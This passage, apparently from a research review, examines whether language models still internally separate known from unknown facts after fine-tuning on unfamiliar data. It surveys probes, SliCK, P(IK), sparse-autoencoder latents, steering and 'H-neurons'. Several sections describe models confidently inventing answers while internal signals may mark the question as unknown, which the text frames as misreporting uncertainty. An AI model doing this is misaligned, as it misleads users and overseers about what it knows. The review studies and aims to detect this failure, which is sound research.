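# Internal signals of uncertainty before and after fine-tuning on unknown facts

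## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next word from large collections of text, and people widely use them to answer factual questions. Developers often adapt a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. When those examples contain facts the model had not learned, the adapted model tends to answer every question confidently, including questions it has no means of answering. Researchers disagree about whether such a model's internal computation still distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it cannot. If it does, fine-tuning changed how the model answers but left its internal record of which questions it can answer largely unchanged.

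Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model, which declined to answer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a similar model on thousands of questions about the birthplaces of people unknown to it, each paired with an answer that simply names a town, with no hedging. Suppose the model is then asked where Michael Batkin was born, and it names a town without expressing doubt.

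Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the closest real experiment, using Google's PaLM 2-S, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. Their data included 7,921 training questions of the form "Where was [E] born?", and the model never answered 4,170 of them correctly under repeated prompting. Below, an unknown fact is one that fails this kind of test before fine-tuning (their sorting method, SliCK, also grades the known ones). They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, covering birthplaces and eleven other relations. The fine-tuned model gave an answer to every test question, although about a third of the test set was unknown to the original model. PaLM 2-S was a base model that had not been trained to decline questions, so the experiment shows a model learning to answer everything but can't show how such fine-tuning affects an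 existing habit of caution.

### Training, hidden states and probes

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training of a language model as two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a broad body of text, and its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) change step by step so that it predicts each next word better. The model gains most of its factual knowledge in this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with the answers they want and adjust the same parameters to make those answers more probable. Each training pair contains only the question and the answer, not whether the model already stored the fact, and the training favours a direct answer either way.

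A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A known/unknown signal is any internal quantity that separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. Researchers usually look for one in the hidden states.

The usual instrument is a linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states from many questions, label each question by whether the model can answer it, and fit a simple classifier to predict the label. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) gives the standard form, here applied to a different property (whether a confident response is wrong):

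p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant offset, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model does not change while the probe learns. A probe may succeed by detecting something simpler than uncertainty, such as the rarer words in hard questions, so careful studies run a control on the text alone. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used only word statistics and text length predicted whether a model would change its answer with an AUROC of 0.564, barely better than guessing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) stresses that even a good probe does not establish that the model acts on what the probe detects.

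AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a known question) above a random negative one (an unknown question). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if fine-tuning pushed every hidden state the same distance along w, every probe score would rise but the AUROC would not change.

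Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are right. Internal and stated confidence can differ in calibration. For one forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on the hidden states and 0.093 for the probability the model wrote out.

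### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses compete to explain what fine-tuning on unknown facts does, and more than one may hold for the same model.

The first is a changed answering policy, in which the known/unknown signal survives but no longer governs the answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for this most clearly in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset, which made it much less likely to admit ignorance. Only 60 update steps of training on honest refusals then restored much of the lost behaviour. They take the speed of recovery as a hint that the underlying awareness was still there. This is weaker evidence than their probe results, because a short course of training might also build a new habit of refusing that is largely unrelated to the old one.

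Under changed internal confidence, the signal itself changes, so the model represents unknown questions as known. Anthropic's researchers produced a similar effect by intervening on Claude's internal features. They found features that are active for familiar people and that suppress the model's default refusal. When they switched on these "known answer" features during a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Similar misfires occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person. Fine-tuning might switch such features on permanently, and a probe would then score Batkin as known.

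The damaged-recall hypothesis is that fine-tuning impairs the storage or retrieval of old facts, such as other people's birthplaces that the model used to give correctly. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new individuals. Performance on the original individuals collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links a similar fall in accuracy on real question-answering data to changes in the model's attention to the key names in a question. Damaged recall does not by itself explain why the model invented a town for Batkin, because it had no earlier memory of him.

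The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, assuming that only that hypothesis is true and that researchers label questions by what the model can answer after training.

| Hypothesis | Probe's ranking (AUROC, known against unknown) | Probe's average score | Output confidence | Accuracy on facts known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answering policy | Stays about the same | Stays low on unknown questions | Rises on unknown questions | Holds |
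| Changed internal confidence | Falls if unknown questions catch up with known ones; holds if all scores rise together | Rises on unknown questions | Rises on unknown questions | Holds |
| Damaged recall | Holds if the signal tracks present recall | Falls on forgotten facts if the signal tracks present recall; otherwise stays high | No firm prediction; wrong answers may stay confident | Falls |

Output confidence, meaning the probability a model gives to its own answer and any confidence it states, is the least useful measure for separating the hypotheses. Either a changed policy or changed internal confidence would raise it, so nearly everyone expects it to rise. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that probability-based scores do tend towards overconfidence after fine-tuning, in many cases for reasons unrelated to output quality.

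The two probe columns have to be read together, because a high AUROC after fine-tuning rules out the complete loss of the signal but not a shift in the scores. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models made confident wrong predictions about people absent from the training data, but were less confident overall than they were about people in it. This finding concerns the models' outputs, but it shows how a score can be far too high on unknown cases and still rank them below the known ones.

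To detect a general shift in the scores, researchers need to keep the probe fitted to the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. If they fit a fresh probe instead, its new offset b absorbs any general rise in the scores, and the average score looks normal again. But the original probe can fail even when the information is still there, because fine-tuning may preserve the signal but move it to a different direction in the hidden state. A fresh probe can still find the signal in its new direction, so a study needs both probes to fill in the whole table.

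### Two outcomes called hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different outcomes, and much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from mixing them.

Some researchers use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues define the word this way, as do Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The 2026 paper treats hallucination as forgetting and distinguishes it from errors caused by gaps in pretraining. Others mean a confident answer to a question that the model never could answer. Kang and colleagues use this sense when they write about plausible responses to unfamiliar questions, and Shi and colleagues are concerned with the same kind of fabrication.

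Kaplan and colleagues report that fine-tuning degrades knowledge, while Shi and colleagues report that the model's awareness of its limits survives. Both findings could be true of one model, though the two literatures seem to conflict. The held-out test set in the Kaplan study contains only facts the original model knew well, so it doesn't measure whether the model has stopped admitting ignorance. The honesty tests in the Shi study score refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions, and a model could do well on them after forgetting a lot.

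Before either paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) drew a related distinction between errors where the model lacks the answer and errors where it has the answer but still gets the question wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the surrounding prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong without any training. An instruction to be factual corrected a fair share of these errors, but almost none of the errors from ignorance. In fine-tuning studies, one wrong answer to a formerly easy question is therefore poor evidence of forgetting, because a change of prompt can produce the same result. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own definition, since a model that fails a question it once answered may have lost the fact entirely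 or may still encode something of it.

### Three groups of questions, and why the labels expire

After fine-tuning, the questions of interest fall into three groups, which behave differently enough that an average over them means little.

*Trained facts, now memorised* are facts the model did not know before fine-tuning and has since learned. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reached 94.6% accuracy on them. A confident answer about one of these facts is correct, and a probe that scores these questions as known is working properly.

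*Held-out known questions* are questions that the original model answered reliably and that were not used in fine-tuning. A drop in accuracy on them is a sign of damaged recall. In the same experiment, accuracy on them peaked at 93% and ended at 78%, whereas a model fine-tuned only on known facts finished at about 96%.

*Held-out unknown questions.* The model could not answer these before fine-tuning and has had no chance to learn the answers since. Michael Batkin belongs in this group, and the main dispute over internal signals concerns it. Gekhman and colleagues found that none of their fine-tuned models exceeded 3.2% accuracy on these questions. Some studies use a different kind of question as a substitute. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) explains that FalseQA, the dataset on which Shi and colleagues trained their probes, uses unanswerable questions that rest on false premises. Detecting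 that a question makes no sense is a different task from detecting that the model lacks the answer to a sensible one, and a signal for the first may survive fine-tuning when a signal for the second does not.

Fine-tuning can change which questions a model can answer, so researchers have to relabel questions as "known" or "unknown" on the fine-tuned model. The change can be large even when training adds no new facts. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model only on questions it already answered well. Its score still improved on 69% of the questions where it had given the right answer a probability below one half. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on trivia. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on the trained questions and fell from 67.2% to 54.6%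 on held-out ones. The researchers relabelled the questions and compared the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer with what the updated model could answer. On held-out questions, the AUROC of that judgement fell from 0.688 to 0.519, barely above chance. The judgement is an output, so the drop is equally consistent with a change in the model's policy for saying yes or no and a change in its internal confidence.

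Labels made before fine-tuning can make a sound probe look damaged. A probe that perfectly tracked the fine-tuned model's present ability would give forgotten questions the same low score as questions the model never could answer. With the 78% figure from Kaplan and colleagues, 22% of the questions labelled "known" before fine-tuning would tie with the unknown ones, and the probe's AUROC on those labels would be 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. In the harshest case Gekhman and colleagues tried, long training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on the best-known facts fell to 55.8%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78 by the same arithmetic. The old labels are still useful, because distinguishing a forgotten fact from one the model never knew requires labels from both before and after fine-tuning.

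### Why the answer matters for honesty

Shi and colleagues divide honesty into recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing that recognition faithfully. A model that invents a birthplace while its internal signal marks the question as unknown fails at expression, because it misreports its uncertainty. If the signal has changed to mark the question as known, the invented answer is closer to a sincere error, because it matches an internal state that is itself wrong. Whether a probe reading should count as what a model believes is a further problem. Scoring only for correctness does not separate these two failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticises hallucination research for mostly not distinguishing a model that was wrong and confident from one that was wrong and suitably unsure.

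The two faults need different repairs. If the signal survives, a developer could use a probe to flag invented answers, or retrain the model to use the signal when it answers. If the signal has moved, the probe will wrongly classify the invented birthplace as known, and the developer will need a check from outside the model. Even a surviving signal may not reliably separate true answers from false ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and that a false answer built from real associations can produce signals much like those of a true one.

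## How training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer anyway

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by someone else, who may know things the model does not. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) worked out what follows from that mismatch. Suppose an answer x depends on a fact h, such as the name of a town, which the writer knew and the model does not. The best available imitation is

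P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over every possible town. Sampling from this formula amounts to picking a town according to how likely each one seems, then writing as a person would who really knew it was that town. The imitator guesses the fact but copies the writer's confidence, and nothing in the output marks the guess.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarised. He described a pretrained model as a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it has stored. But if the graph lacks the title of the film about Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer even when it hasn't stored the fact, although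 the answer is true. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more for this reason.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) described two possible effects of training on an unknown fact. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Developers can't simply avoid such examples, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Goldberg therefore favoured reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained on their scores, since invented answers would mostly score badly.

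Some readers objected in the comments under his essay. One argued that if training updates all of a model's weights, it also updates the stored facts, so the model learns the new fact as it would in pretraining. Another asked for real evidence, but there was no controlled experiment to cite in April 2023. That reader also pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised model hallucinated less than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

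### One training step on a known and an unknown fact

Suppose a model sometimes declines to answer, and each of its answers is a single token. Training reduces the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target answer. Each training step pushes up the target's raw score in proportion to 1 − p.

For a known birthplace, p might already be 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 and the weight update is small. The update strengthens the route the model already uses, from the name to the stored town to a plain answer.

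Suppose a model is asked for a birthplace it doesn't know. It gives a probability of 0.5 to "I don't know" and spreads the other half over many towns, with 0.0005 on the right one. The loss is 7.6, and the push toward the right town is close to its maximum. Storing the fact, so that the right town's probability rises to 0.9, would cut the loss by about 7.5, but only for this question. If the model just stops answering "I don't know", every town's probability doubles and the loss falls by only 0.69, but the same reduction applies to every other unknown question. Learning which towns come up often in such answers also lowers the loss a little on all of them.

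Thousands of unknown examples all train the model not to decline, while storing each fact requires a separate change to the model. The model therefore plausibly learns a general habit of answering before it learns the individual facts. Training on known examples also discourages declining, but it has little effect because the model rarely declines on those.

The loss depends only on the output, so training can lower it equally well by changing the model's answering policy or its internal confidence. The training objective alone doesn't determine which change occurs.

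### The first controlled test

To test the conjecture, Gekhman and colleagues first had to establish what their model knew. Using a method they called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four questions of the same kind with their answers. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then compared all 170 answers to each question with the correct one.

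| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

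When the researchers used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model later answered more of the "Unknown" questions correctly, which suggests that some of those facts were already stored in the model before fine-tuning.

They then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, varying only the share of Unknown facts. They stopped training some models when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten epochs (passes through the data). They trained the others for 50 epochs, by which point those models had learned every training example.

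The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, they had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, removing them made test accuracy much higher, and the gain grew with the share of Unknown examples. The models got worse at other questions because they learned the Unknown facts, not simply because those facts were in the training data.

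A simple linear equation describes the trend well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

Accuracy is in percent, and the equation accounts for 86% of the variation across training mixtures and epochs. Each additional tenth of the training set made up of fitted Unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the effect was smaller (a coefficient of 3.0 instead of 8.3) but followed the same pattern, so training on where places are located could hurt answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this spread as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds. However, they measured accuracy, which would also fall if training had damaged stored facts.

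In their last experiment, they replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-known, half-Unknown training set with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. The model trained on real answers responded to every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Relabelling therefore kept the accuracy of the model's answers from falling with longer training. However, the relabelled model correctly answered only about 36% of all test questions at the early stopping point, compared with 43% for the other model, so it had also declined some questions it could probably have answered.

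Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) reproduced it in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral with seven different shares of Unknown facts.

The effect also depends on the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* used invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth, and replaced known facts about one attribute with unknown ones. As long as some known examples of that attribute stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. Without any known examples of that attribute, even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy, possibly because no example then rewards the model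 for recalling that attribute.

### Where the answers to unfamiliar questions come from

Gekhman and colleagues measured how often the fine-tuned model was wrong, while Kang and colleagues asked what a model outputs when it has no answer and whether its training data determine that output.

Their hypothesis starts from the same difficulty as the invented example above. A model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They call the best such answer an intelligent "blind guess":

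P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i)

Here s_i is the training target for example i, L is the loss, and the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. P_unf does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model's output distribution would move towards P_unf as test questions became less familiar.

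The researchers measured how unfamiliar each example was to the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, before fine-tuning. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the score was the negative log probability of the correct letter. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned several copies of the model, changing only the labels on the unfamiliar examples.

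Two models were trained on different sets of MMLU questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the second, the correct answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly over the four letters, but those to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's average predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

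The TriviaQA experiment used three training sets. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often as familiarity fell. The third training set was a control with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity. The model trained on it declined about equally often at every level of familiarity. The second model's selective caution therefore came from which questions had "I don't know" labels, not from how many did.

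Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Kang and colleagues scored a correct answer +2 and a wrong one −3. In one version, declining also scored −3. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which beats declining, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, declining scored 0, and the model increasingly declined. Under that reward, answering beats declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 60%, so the best policy needs some way to tell likely correct answers from likely wrong ones. These results qualify Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning, since a badly chosen reward also teaches a model to guess.

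The effect also appeared in reward models, which score other models' answers. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, the model later rated unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were.

### Does a trace of familiarity survive?

Schulman had suggested that language models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. The Kang results seem to support him. A model computes its output from its hidden states, so if its answers change systematically as questions become less familiar, its hidden states must change too. By this argument, some signal that distinguishes known from unknown facts remains after fine-tuning.

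The argument holds for the models that learned to decline selectively, but they were trained to use the uncertainty signal. The question here is whether it also holds for a model trained to give a confident answer every time. The closest match is the TriviaQA model trained on true answers, but its rising error rate proves little, because any model that lacks the facts will get more answers wrong, with or without a signal. The MMLU model that drifted towards B and C is better evidence, because it always had to pick a letter and still answered unfamiliar questions differently. But its training also encouraged this difference, since unfamiliar questions had their own pattern of answers.

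An internal trace of whether a fact is known need not be the model's estimate of its own knowledge. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, which is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. A fine-tuned language model could behave similarly. Suppose that recall adds to the score of a particular answer when a fact is stored and adds nothing when it isn't. The model would then give its default answer whenever recall is weak. Training would shape that default mostly on unfamiliar examples, because recall already produces the right answer on familiar ones. No part of the model would have to assess what it knows, but a probe could still pick up the strength of recall, which would count as a known/unknown signal in the sense used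 here.

A more damaging possibility is that the trace reflects the question and has little to do with the model's memory. Text-only controls are meant to catch this. Some kinds of question are harder than others. In Gekhman and colleagues' test set, about 5% of questions asking which country a place is in are Unknown, compared with about half of those asking where a person was born. A classifier that ranked questions only by how often their template is Unknown would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the published counts. The model trained to say "I don't know" could have learned much of its caution from these differences between templates.

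*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well question-side shortcuts predict a model's errors. The study trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get wrong, using the output of a sentence encoder that had only 22.7 million parameters and no access to Llama. Across six data sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Many published results for probes on hidden states are not much higher.

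But the shortcuts did not explain all of the probe's performance. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions from several domains, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89 and the small encoder scored 0.83. When the researchers tested on domains that were absent from the probe's training data, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, which doubled the probe's lead. On HotpotQA, another question-answering set, the probe scored 0.73 and the encoder 0.55 after the researchers removed questions that offered a choice of two answers.

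Seo and colleagues use the difference between the two scores to measure the model's awareness of its own knowledge, but this measure is only approximate. The hidden states may contain features of the question that a small encoder misses, which would inflate the difference. The encoder may also detect that a name is obscure. Obscurity is a real clue to what Llama has stored, so subtracting it would make the difference too small. Their tests also don't compare the same model before and after training on unknown facts.

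A stricter test would use questions that look the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The invented biographies in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* come close. The researchers trained the model on some of the people beforehand and held others back, so if the split was random, neither the wording of a question nor the obscurity of a name reveals which group a person belongs to. They used the data to study accuracy and attention. A probe that could separate the two groups both before and after fine-tuning on unknown facts would have to be detecting something about the model's memory.

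## Internal signs of known and unknown questions, and what chat training does to them

Fine-tuning can preserve or destroy a known/unknown signal only if the model already had one. Much of the work on whether models have such a signal starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In that 2022 paper, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they could answer it. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

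For each question in TriviaQA, the model wrote 30 answers, sampled with some randomness. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The researchers added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict these labels from the last token of the question. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, then ranked new trivia questions well, and its probabilities were well calibrated. Other tasks gave mixed results, as these AUROC values show:

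| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story endings | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained on trivia alone was often badly calibrated on the other tasks, mostly because its probabilities were too low. On arithmetic it ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks.

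P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added text.

Kadavath and colleagues updated the whole model along with the new output, so the training may have created some of the signal they measured. A linear probe on an unchanged model would be better evidence of the signal that existed before training. P(IK) might also just measure how hard a question is for any model.

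One test of this compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data, using the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. General difficulty can't explain this, because both models would then score the same group higher. But the gaps are small, so most of what P(IK) measures is probably common to both models.

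A model's statements about its knowledge are a poor guide to whether it has an internal signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes ESMA, a training method that makes a model's replies to "Do you know the answer?" agree with its actual answers. Before this training, the model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?". On another question, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed, made-up answer when those words were added.

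### Finding latents for known and unknown names

More recent work leaves the model unchanged and looks for the signal in its hidden states. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a hidden state into simpler parts. For a hidden state x, the calculation is

a(x) = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x) · W_dec + b_dec

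The first line turns x into a longer list of numbers, a(x), whose entries are the latents. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second line rebuilds x by adding one fixed direction for each active latent, weighted by how active it is. Training brings the rebuilt state close to the original and penalises every active latent. As a result, only a few latents are active on any one token, and many of them have a meaning people can recognise.

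The researchers used existing autoencoders for the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed entities as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

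They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name and gave each latent a separation score:

score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A latent active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For latents that detect unknown names, the score is the percentage for unknown names minus the percentage for known ones. To find the most general latents, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and picked the one whose lowest score was highest. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

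Some latents were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. Scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best latents distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" latent was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" latent on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

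The separation is less clean on new names. Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latent was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama, while the "known" latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. In Gemma 2 2B, at least two in five titles activated neither latent. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, but a single latent is still an incomplete detector.

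The latents probably don't just reflect how predictable the words in a name are. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.067) between a latent's activity and the probability the model had given to the token. But this result doesn't show whether the latents reflect the model's ability to recall facts about a person or how often the name appeared in its training data, since the two usually go together.

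Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extended the work beyond English and found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, though it may have recognised the tower.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for latents that predict wrong answers. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and kept only the questions it had tried to answer. One latent, read just before the answer began, separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same latent is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. This latent is closer to the signal of interest because the chat model answered even when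 the latent indicated a likely error.

### Steering the chat model with directions from the base model

To test whether these latents influence the answer, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a latent's direction d to the hidden state:

x_new = x + α · d

The researchers added a latent at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question, then counted how many of 100 questions about unknown entities the model declined to answer. They used ten random latents as a baseline. With the "unknown" latent raised, the model declined almost all of the questions, and it also declined one about a famous basketball player.

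Raising the "known" latent had a weaker effect. The unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers raised the "known" latent. Across the whole set of questions, however, refusals fell only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It seems easier to make these models decline with a single latent than to make them invent answers.

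The steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. In one example, the answer was sensitive to steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered chat model answered Berlin, although he was unknown to it. At moderate strengths of the "unknown" latent, it replied that it had no access to such information. At some higher strengths, it called him a professional soccer player.

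The researchers got clearer evidence by removing a direction. They changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction:

W_new = W − W · dᵀ · d

Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, which shows that the chat model was already using it when it declined. Adding a large vector shows only that the model reacts to the direction.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet a direction found there controlled whether the chat model declined to answer for lack of knowledge. Developers encourage such refusals in later training, and Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions training data chosen for this purpose. The simplest explanation is that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names and chat training connected it to refusal. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

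The same latents also affect recall. Some attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Raising the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even for known names, though the top latent in Gemma 2 9B had little effect. If fine-tuning changed this signal, it could change both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to retrieve facts. It would then be hard to distinguish a change in internal confidence from damaged recall.

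### Evidence from single neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, also traced a signal back to the base model, but they started from individual neurons in the chat model. They measured how much each neuron contributed as the model answered trivia questions, then fitted a classifier using as few neurons as possible. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict whether an answer was invented, with 70% to 84% accuracy across six models. The same neurons also predicted invented answers in the corresponding base models.

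These neurons may have more to do with the answering policy than with knowledge. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. Such a neuron could predict made-up answers because it makes the model comply, even if it carries no information about the model's knowledge.

It is also unclear how well the signal generalizes. When Gao and colleagues moved the classifier from trivia to biomedical questions, accuracy fell by only 3 to 12 points. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, accuracy was over 70% in five models but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than a classifier built on random neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested six subjects, including law, finance, moral reasoning and flaws in computer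 code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same subject, and 0.563 when it was tested on a different one. Gao and colleagues may have seen a smaller drop because biomedical questions, like trivia, test factual recall. A detector that works on trivia needs to be tested on legal questions before anyone uses it for them.

### What carries over from the base model, and what does not

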